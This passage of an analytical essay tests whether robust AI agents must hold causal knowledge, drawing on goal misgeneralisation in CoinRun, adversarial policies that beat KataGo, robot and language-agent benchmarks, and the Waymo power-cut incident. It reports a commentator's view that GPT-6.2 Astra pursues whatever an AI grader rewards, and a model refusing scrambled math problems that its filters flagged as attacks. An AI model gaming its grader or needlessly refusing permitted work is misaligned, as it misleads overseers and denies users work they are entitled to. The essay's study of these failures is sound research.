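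If a model's training data are broad enough, they already cover many changes that look new to an outsider, and the model may need no causal knowledge to cope with them. For example, fog is not a distribution shift for a car whose software was trained on driving in fog.

Developers can also create coverage artificially. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped, flipped and changed the colours of their training photographs, and they suspected that this was one reason ordinary training did so well. They describe this as a way to remove features, since a network trained on images of the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. They also note that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some cartoons.

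The gene example shows that coverage and causal knowledge aren't entirely separate explanations. If the batches had moved X by 3 units in either direction instead of 1, ordinary regression would have given a coefficient of 1.18. Its error at a shift of 3 would have been 4.64 instead of 7.22, which is lower than the causal coefficient's error. As the batches vary more, the coefficient gets closer to 1, because more of the variation in X comes from outside and therefore shows what X does to Y. A million more experiments in the original batches would have left the coefficient at 1.67, so a large dataset helps only if it contains more varied interventions.

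A model that also knows which batch it is in can do better without learning anything causal. It can learn one rule for batches that raise X by 3, Y = 2X − 3, and another for batches that lower X by 3, Y = 2X + 3. Each rule gives the best possible predictions for its batches, but the model can learn both without being able to work out the right rule for a batch that raises X by 5.

In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. A large dataset can't guarantee it if the same accidental correlation runs through all the data. It is harder to establish how much of a model's robustness comes from its training data's coverage, because that requires knowing what the data contained.

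Robustness can also come from using many accidental correlations at once. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses why combining models that rely on different features helps. Suppose three shortcuts each fail in 10% of new environments, independently of one another. A majority vote among them fails in only 2.8% of new environments, compared with 10% for a model that relies on one shortcut. The vote lowers the average failure rate without any causal knowledge, but it still fails in environments where two of the shortcuts break together, and the robustness premise covers those environments too.

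### What the defenders concede

Defenders of the causal account can accept nearly all of this evidence. Richens and Everitt argue that causal representations are necessary for strong guarantees of robustness, not for a good benchmark score. In the gene example, ordinary regression does well at a shift of 1, but its error at a shift of 10 is about 48. It doesn't satisfy the robustness premise, so its success under mild shifts isn't a counterexample. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, but they object that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. They think advocates of causal methods should now have to produce real benchmarks where those methods perform better.

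The defence is sound, but if mild shifts don't require causal knowledge, even a long record of success under them doesn't prove that a system has any. A developer relying on such a record might even choose the wrong predictor. If they compared the three gene predictors at shifts of up to 1, they would pick ordinary regression every time and learn of its weakness only after a larger shift. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts still reveal some causal knowledge, but they leave the question of how much to future work.

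Causal knowledge may not carry over to new places either. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists seldom expect causal relations to hold everywhere. They give the example of smaller classes, which improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. An agent with a perfect causal model of schools in Tennessee would still need to learn how California differs. The theorem handles this by assuming that the agent is given a description of the shift, which none of the predictors in these experiments received in full.

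The case for causal knowledge is stronger when a decision removes a condition that held in the training data. Nastl and Hardt suggest one such task for future benchmarks, predicting which pneumonia patients would die if they were outside hospital. Hospital records reflect the care that patients received, so a dangerous condition can look harmless if doctors treat everyone who has it intensively. A model can safely rely on that pattern to predict deaths in the hospital, but not to decide whom to send home, because those patients won't get the treatment that kept the others alive.

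## Measured robustness of game-playing agents, robots and self-driving cars

Game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars make long series of decisions that change their surroundings, whereas a doctor deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home makes only one. The relevant version of the theorem is therefore the one that allows mediated decisions. Researchers usually test such systems zero-shot and don't tell them what has changed.

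### The wrong target in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin, avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still ran to the far right and generally ignored the coin.

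Moving the coin is an intervention in the theorem's sense, because it sets one variable and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Choosing the position at random makes it a mixture of interventions. The shift should also be easy to handle, because the coin is visible and going to it is the best policy wherever it lies.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a script that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidents. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

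Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation, from a loss of competence, where the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures incur the same regret, because only the coin scores. An agent that dies early and one that runs past the coin each lose 10 points compared with a policy that fetches it, so both violate the robustness premise.

But the two failures suggest different things about what the agent has learned. An agent that dodges every monster on its way to the wrong place must have learned a good deal about how the game works. It might have low regret wherever the coin was if it were scored on reaching the right-hand end, and the theorem could then apply with that goal as the utility function. But an observer would have to know this goal to recover a causal model from the agent's choices, because the recovery procedure takes the utility function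 as given.

A little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin at varied positions in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere.

Without such variety, the training data may not determine what the goal is. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training showed whether the reward depended on colour or shape, so no training method could have guaranteed low regret from that experience alone.

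### Training on the levels with the most regret

A designer can add informative levels only after noticing they are missing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how an adversary could find these levels instead.

Ordinary training maximises average reward. For example, a mouse in a maze might earn a reward of at most 1 for finding cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave the habit in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

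Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V^π(θ)]

Here θ is a level, V*(θ) is the highest expected reward achievable in it, and V^π(θ) is the expected reward policy π achieves. An adversary selects levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that runs to the corner can lose the whole reward when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε under any distribution of levels, provided it can observe which level it is in. This guarantee is essentially the robustness premise with levels in place of interventions, but it covers only the levels available to the adversary.

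Experiments tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of informative training levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training succeeded only when that share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. The best regret-based method succeeded at every share tested in all three games. But it relied on a program that calculated the best achievable score in each maze, which is rarely possible outside small games.

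A more practical version estimated the best achievable score in a level from the highest score the agent had reached there. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, this did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom got a high score by chance in the informative levels, so the adversary tended to underestimate the agent's regret there. Anyone testing whether an agent meets the robustness premise has the same difficulty estimating regret.

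### Go programs and unusual opponents

A game can also change because the opponent plays differently. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They won more than 97% of their games against it, even when it searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Their best-known trick is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Amateurs can beat these programs, so KataGo's regret against them is close to the maximum.

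An opponent's moves are part of KataGo's environment. Fixing those moves in advance would be a combination of local interventions, but an opponent who reacts to the board chooses moves based on other variables, so replacing one such opponent with another isn't a local intervention. An agent robust to all local interventions would still have enough information to handle the new opponent if it were given a description of that opponent.

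KataGo's defeats also show that an agent can have a causal model and still have high regret. KataGo uses the rules of Go to search through continuations, so it has an exact model of how each move changes the board. It fails because it misjudges which stones will survive. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem shows that the best policy can be worked out from an exact model, but it sets no limit on how much computation that takes.

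In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to add positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training. This reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but training the attacker further, with 8% as much computing power as the defence used, raised it to 92%. A different attacker found a new way to win by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

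The second defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. More search made this attacker less effective, but another won 42% of its games even at 65,536 steps per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat that program too.

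*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes the two designs. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, it lost to the original attacker in 24% of games, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked strong until someone trained a new attacker against them.

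### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where objects start.

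When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task, models that had scored above 90% often fell to 0%. Some reached for where an object had been in training even after the researchers had removed it. The strongest model tested, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects, while the other two scored zero.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to the same benchmark. Most are interventions in the theorem's sense. Moving the camera, dimming a light or changing the robot's starting pose sets a variable from outside, and random sensor noise is a mixture of interventions. Adding an unfamiliar object is harder to classify, because it can introduce new variables. Rewording an instruction changes neither the scene nor the goal, but asking for a different object is a task shift.

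The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the robot's starting pose changed. OpenVLA-OFT started at 97.1% and kept most of its score when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, but this is not evidence that it understood them, because it was largely ignoring them. In one group of tasks, its success rate barely changed when the instruction was blank and fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object.

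Models from 2026 do better on several of these changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces MCF-Proto, which expresses movements relative to the current scene instead of in fixed coordinates. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CSWAM*, present a model that learns to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to act. These are success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent, with an older model called X-VLA for comparison:

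| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | MCF-Proto | CSWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 23.4 | 69.7 | 85.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9 | 89.7 | 66.0 | 52.1 |
| Instruction wording | 79.5 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 88.2 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Background | 93.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 62.7 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 71.8 | 82.1 | 73.6 |

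Every row has at least one model that scores above 80%, so none of these changes makes the tasks impossible. But the premise requires one agent to cope with all of the changes, and every model scores 66% or below on at least one row. The agent must also cope with combinations of changes, and Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects would suggest.

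More varied training data helped unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in varied scenes. This raised its score from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% in tests with a changed starting pose.

### Unfamiliar scenes in RoboTwin

RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of 50 simulated tasks for robots with two arms. Each task has a clean version and a randomised one, in which features such as the background vary. The randomised versions are roughly a mixture of interventions on the scene's appearance.

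Liu and colleagues trained their model, CSWAM, and an earlier one, FastWAM, on clean scenes only. FastWAM succeeded in 76.7% of clean trials and 10.2% of randomised ones, while CSWAM succeeded in 84.5% and 45.2%. CSWAM adds a short history of past images and a video encoder that is less sensitive to surface appearance. Liu and colleagues tested these two changes separately only with randomised scenes in the training data, so it isn't clear which of them produced the gain in unfamiliar scenes. The word "causal" in the model's full name, Causal Semantic World Action Model, refers to using only past and present images, not to a causal model in the theorem's sense.

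The same pattern appeared on real robots. Liu and colleagues tested CSWAM and FastWAM on sorting toys and folding a towel in new surroundings. In some trials, they also changed the lighting, table, objects and containers. CSWAM succeeded in 70% of all trials and FastWAM in 27.5%. With all of these changed, CSWAM still sorted the toys in 75% of trials but folded the towel in only 10%.

Other models have since done better in simulation. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that its model, PatchWAM, achieved 91.6% in clean scenes and 66.7% in randomised ones after training only on clean scenes. When training included randomised scenes, it achieved 96.0% in clean scenes and 96.2% in randomised ones. The best policy could therefore achieve at least 96.2% in randomised scenes, so the regret there is at least 51 percentage points for CSWAM trained on clean scenes and at least 29 for PatchWAM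 trained the same way.

A small drop in success rate between clean and randomised scenes would not be enough to show low regret. GigaBrain-0.7, which did best on randomised scenes in PatchWAM's comparison, succeeded in 67.9% of attempts in those scenes and 66.8% in clean ones. It still failed about a third of the time in scenes where another policy almost always succeeds.

The strongest robot policies can nevertheless cope with many natural changes. *LD4WAM* (2026) describes a model, trained partly on videos of people, that averaged 94.0% in clean RoboTwin scenes and 92.8% in randomised ones. In its real-world demonstrations, a robot tidied a desk, folded a shirt and handed over a mug with objects and backgrounds it had never encountered. These results don't show how the robot would perform under the extreme interventions that the theorem includes.

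### A power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at dark junctions, some in the middle, where other cars had to swerve around them.

The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

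Turning off one traffic light is a hard intervention, and a city-wide outage is a large combination of them. Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages, but that didn't guarantee it would work with hundreds of dark signals. The cars depended on a shared supply of confirmations and affected one another's routes. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an approach treating each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam.

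Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This update turns an unknown shift into a partly known one, which brings the cars slightly closer to the theorem's policy oracle. Nobody can calculate the cars' regret from Waymo's account, because it leaves out how many crossings went wrong and how quickly the best possible fleet could have moved through the gridlock.

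### High averages and large worst-case regret

A model's average success can be high while its regret is large under particular conditions. LD4WAM's model averaged 92.8% in randomised RoboTwin scenes but only 69% at arranging blocks by size. FastWAM, trained with randomised scenes, succeeded 98% of the time on that task, so the regret of LD4WAM's model there was at least 29 percentage points. The effect of a shift can also vary greatly between tasks. In *SWAM* (2026), another robot model's success at shaking a bottle fell from 100% to 98% between RoboTwin's easy and hard settings, while its success at opening a microwave fell from 86% to 4%.

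A model can handle mild versions of a change but do much worse under stronger ones. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested a version of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 robot model at three strengths of camera shake. The model's success rate was 66% at the lowest strength, 64% at the next and 31.5% at the highest, so a test that stopped at the second strength would have missed the sharp drop.

Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. If an agent always fails under a condition that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the failures lower its average success by only 0.1 percentage points, and 100 random trials have a 90% chance of missing the condition. Average-regret theorems such as Nayebi's can still apply to this agent, but it doesn't satisfy the robustness premise, however rare the condition is.

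Searching for failures works better, as the attacks on KataGo show, but the worst failure found is only a lower bound on the worst-case regret. When the original attacker stopped winning against the retrained KataGo, the program's worst-case regret looked much smaller than it was. To get an upper bound, researchers would have to check every relevant change or prove that no unchecked change could do more harm.

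## Measured robustness of language models and the agents built on them

Researchers rarely know what a large language model trained on, whereas they usually know which scenes a robot trained on and can tell whether a moved camera is new to it. A question that looks unfamiliar may have appeared in the language model's training data in almost the same words, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of robustness.

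Researchers therefore have to construct situations that are likely to be new. They rewrite well-known problems, redefine words, pose problems that nobody has solved, interfere with an agent's tools, or train a model from scratch on data they control. The robustness premise does not cover all of these changes.

### Rewritten mathematics problems

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. The 2024 GSM-Symbolic benchmark uses templates made from 100 of them to generate 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. All 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, which the benchmark's creators took as a sign that language models don't reason logically. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) recounts that in another variant, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. If the clause is irrelevant,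 such as a remark about the colour of the apples being counted, the right answer and the best achievable score stay the same, so the whole drop is regret.

The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With just 100 original problems, chance affects the scores considerably, and a model that solves 85 of them has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining significant results.

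A model that multiplies large numbers badly still has regret, since a calculator would get those answers right, but this regret comes from poor arithmetic and doesn't show that the model misunderstood the problem. Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the added clauses, so the largest drops in the original study remain valid for the models of that time.

Newer models are much more robust. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models, but these models did badly on questions with impossible premises, which they should have declined to answer.

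In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, in 13 ways. Some versions redefined words, so that "most" meant "least". Others reversed the word order, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt gave the rule wherever a transformation needed explaining, so the benchmark tests robustness to known shifts.

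GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open-weight models lost about half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attack. A refusal lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer if only correct answers score. Newer models have since replaced all three named models.

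However high they get, these scores are little evidence of causal knowledge, because a model could be perfectly robust to rewritten mathematics problems without knowing anything about causes. A well-posed problem contains everything that determines its answer, so the best policy is to solve it as stated, whatever the mix of problems. Domain dependence therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply.

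### Training a model on known data

To be certain that a test is new to a model, researchers must control all of the model's training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) did this by training language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. It then tested their chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, on problems that differed from the training data in task, length or format. The paper calls this reasoning a "brittle mirage" because it broke down when the tests fell outside the training distribution.

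This design lets researchers know what is new to the model, but it makes the test less realistic. A model that has seen only narrow, artificial data has had little chance to learn anything more general. Adding a little variety to training largely stopped the CoinRun agents from ignoring the coin. The failures in DataAlchemy may likewise be due to how little variety the models had seen, rather than a limit on step-by-step reasoning.

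Frontier models don't break down so easily when format or length changes. GPT-5.4 does only slightly worse on average when problems are scrambled, which suggests that it can handle changes in format, and models' success on software projects that take days suggests that they can handle longer tasks. Some of this success may be due to training data that covered similar cases.

### Problems that nobody had solved

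Open mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because training data cannot contain their solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (2026) says that the model helped resolve long-standing open problems before its release. The model also scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. It is hard to maintain that models like this only imitate reasoning they have seen, a view of language models that the GSM-Symbolic results seemed to support.

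Long software projects are a different test, because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of these projects, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. An Anthropic engineer also gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. Over eight days it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed the code, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

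If a project needs 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing them all without an error is 37%. A system that finishes projects of this size almost certainly finds and repairs many of its own mistakes, but we can't tell from one successful demonstration how often it would fail.

Some evidence also comes from unfamiliar equipment. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console, a task for which there seemed to be no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.

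Most of these impressive results concern task shifts. The rules of logic don't change from one theorem to the next, and a programming language usually behaves the same way in a new project. Success on new tasks may not carry over to an environment whose mechanisms have changed.

Nobody can calculate regret on open problems either, because nobody knows how many the best possible mathematician would solve. It might be ten times as many as current models solve, or only a few more.

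### A game with shifting rules

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game that changes during play. The agent moves around a grid, sees only the 25 cells centred on its position, and has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It may misread up to a fifth of the cells it sees, and up to a tenth of its moves fail. Hazards spread, the "weather" shifts every 25 steps and alters how reliable actions are, and the game moves the agent to another cell every 50 steps. After 100 steps, the agent's abilities can also deteriorate.

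The player receives a log of notable events, including shifts in the environment, but has to discover the rules behind them. Success therefore depends partly on test-time learning, which makes the player's task harder than the policy oracle's.

Four of the five models tested were frontier models at the time. On the smallest grid (36 cells), they succeeded in 34% to 50% of games. On the largest (100 cells), Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 38%, Gemini 3 Flash in 32%, GPT-5 mini in 30% and GPT-5.2 in 26%. With only 50 games per grid size, the 12-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance.

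These failure rates overstate regret, because even a perfect player would lose some games. By default, the game places only two key fragments, so the third has to come from a "rule tile" or a hidden cell. A rule tile produces a fragment at most half the time. On a map with two rule tiles and no hidden cells, a player who knew every rule would find the third fragment in at most 75% of games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report the best possible player's success rate, so Gemini 3 Pro's regret could be anywhere from close to zero to several tens of points.

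They also tested each difficulty separately. Some seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it to another cell every ten steps. Being moved may have kept it from searching the same area repeatedly. It may also have made the game easier for every player, in which case the higher score doesn't imply lower regret. Each of these results comes from only five games, so one win changes the score by 20 points.

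Models have since improved at games that involve uncertainty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The cards and maps vary from run to run, but the rules stay the same and players have written about them at length. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can plan under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they can adapt to changed rules.

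### Office work with altered instructions and tools

A more recent test, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), includes models from the second half of 2026. It builds on two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents consists of work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon of long tasks across several software applications. The researchers altered one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedure, the information carried over from earlier work, or the description of its tools. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gives 12 kinds of change.

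A language model checked that each altered task could still be completed. For example, if the change removed necessary information, the agent could recover it by asking a simulated user. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, first unaltered and then with each kind of change, for 300 altered runs per model per benchmark.

Every model did worse on average after the changes. The mean score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, where agents can earn partial credit, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, where they can't. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 34.0 to 29.7 and Claude Opus 5 from 32.0 to 28.3. Each of those two drops is about the value of one task in the unaltered set, so it could be partly chance.

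These tests are closer to the theorem's setting than rewritten mathematics problems are. The agent can't directly see whether a procedure is out of date or a tool works as described, so the best action depends on facts hidden from it. Its actions also change what it sees next, which makes the tasks mediated. Altering a tool's description resembles jamming a wind gauge, because the underlying system works as before but an observation no longer reflects it.

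### Turning scores into regret

Regret depends on the best achievable score after the change, not on how far the agent's own score fell. As in the robot comparisons, other agents' scores give a lower bound on the best achievable score, and the maximum possible score gives an upper bound.

On the altered APEX-Agents tasks, the highest score was GPT-5.6-Sol's 80.6. The best possible policy therefore scores somewhere between 80.6 and 100, apart from sampling error. That puts each model's average regret within these limits:

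| Model | Before | After | Drop | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 4.9 | 0 to 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 to 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 12.8 | 12.4 to 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 33.6 to 53.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 41.6 to 61.0 |

Xu and colleagues call Kimi-K3 the most robust model on this benchmark because its score fell the least. By the premise's standard it is one of the worst, because it scored at least 41.6 points below what was achievable, judging by another model's score. Its score was already low before the tasks changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the original tasks, so it would look like the best choice to anyone who tested only those.

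The upper limits are probably too high, because every altered task had at least one route to success but an agent has no guaranteed way of finding it. For example, if a document gives a wrong but plausible figure, and checking every figure would take too long, even the best policy will sometimes accept the wrong figure.

The regret in the table is also an average over 12 kinds of change, whereas the premise limits regret under each. GPT-5.6-Sol's average drop of 4.9 points could come from a similar small loss under every kind, or from a 58.8-point loss under one kind and no loss under the other 11. Xu and colleagues analyse each kind separately for five models, but not for GPT-5.6-Sol. For those five, removing information from the user's request reduced performance on Toolathlon far more than any other change.

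The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* contains an actual case of a model with a small average loss but a large loss under one condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average loss was only 8%. It solved 99% of the 2024 AIME problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same and the prompt explained both layouts, so a policy that decoded the columns correctly could have solved at least 99% of them. The regret for the column layout is therefore at least 34 points.

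Reporting the worst result instead of the average can make an agent look less robust than it is. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time under each of 12 changes, and researchers test each change on 25 tasks, the lowest of the 12 scores will typically be around 66% by chance alone. Estimating worst-case regret accurately therefore requires many more runs than estimating an average, even for a short list of known changes.

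Some researchers think a worst-case standard is too strict. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) distinguishes uniform robustness, which must hold under every disturbance up to a given size, from probabilistic robustness, which allows performance to fall by more than ε with probability at most β. An agent that fails completely under one disturbance in 100 can satisfy the probabilistic version with β = 0.01. This is a sensible target for a developer, but like a bound on average regret, it is too weak for the original theorem.

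Repeated trials partly correct for misleading averages. *When Tools Fail* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, with a measure called pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. On a test of spreadsheet and report analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would imply a success rate of about 91% per attempt. Repeated trials expose random failures, but not failures under conditions that none of the attempts included.

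### Benchmarks and real work

Real work includes many changes that no benchmark designer has thought of. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

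In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the two newest had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. If Epoch's staff meet that standard, it is achievable, and the models' shortfall counts as regret.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate models' usefulness. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than by what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark, which makes ordinary work a distribution shift for those models.

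AI systems also fall well short on other measures of paid work, although they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects AI can complete from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

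None of these tests can separate poor robustness from a lack of skill, because they don't compare the same task before and after a change. Either problem counts against the premise, which also requires low regret when nothing has changed, but a developer would respond to the two very differently.

Some of the gap may come from models misjudging what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. This is one commentator's judgement, but if he is right, the model resembles the CoinRun agents that ran skilfully to the wrong place.

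### Changes that the agent doesn't notice

Current models come closest to meeting the premise when the prompt shows or explains a change, and remain much further from it when an input is wrong and nothing draws attention to the error.

The clearest evidence comes from *AgentPerturb*, in which Xu and colleagues altered the tools given to one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool lowered the model's success rate by 5.3 points, adding a nonexistent one lowered it by 4.3, and giving a tool a false description lowered it by 21.1. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message, whereas a falsely described tool still runs. Each figure comes from only about 20 altered tasks, and the tasks differed between groups, so the exact ratios between them are unreliable.

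Across all 12 kinds of change to the inputs, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more text tokens on average. The typical run used about as many as before, but a few became extremely long. A utility function that penalized computation would therefore assign regret to some runs that the benchmark scores as successes.

The researchers also read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong. Its most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. In one case it clearly identified a problem but then gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It never raised the possibility that an input had been altered. All 30 cases were failures of one model, so they can't show how often an agent detects a false input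 and recovers.

Such failures are a serious practical weakness, but they aren't direct evidence that the agent lacks a causal model. The theorem's policy oracle receives a description of each shift, whereas these agents had to detect the shifts themselves. An agent misled by a false description of a file reader might act correctly once told that the description is false. Researchers could test this by running the altered tasks again and telling the agent which input had changed and how. If the agent then did nearly as well as the best possible policy, its main weakness would be detecting changes. If it still did badly, it would lack the ability to adapt to known shifts, which the premise requires.

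## Agents that learn during use: what the theorem implies for them

Unlike the theorem's policy oracle, most real agents have to find out what has changed by observing or experimenting. One objection to the theorem is therefore that it describes an agent with an extra sense that detects changes directly and that no change can disturb.

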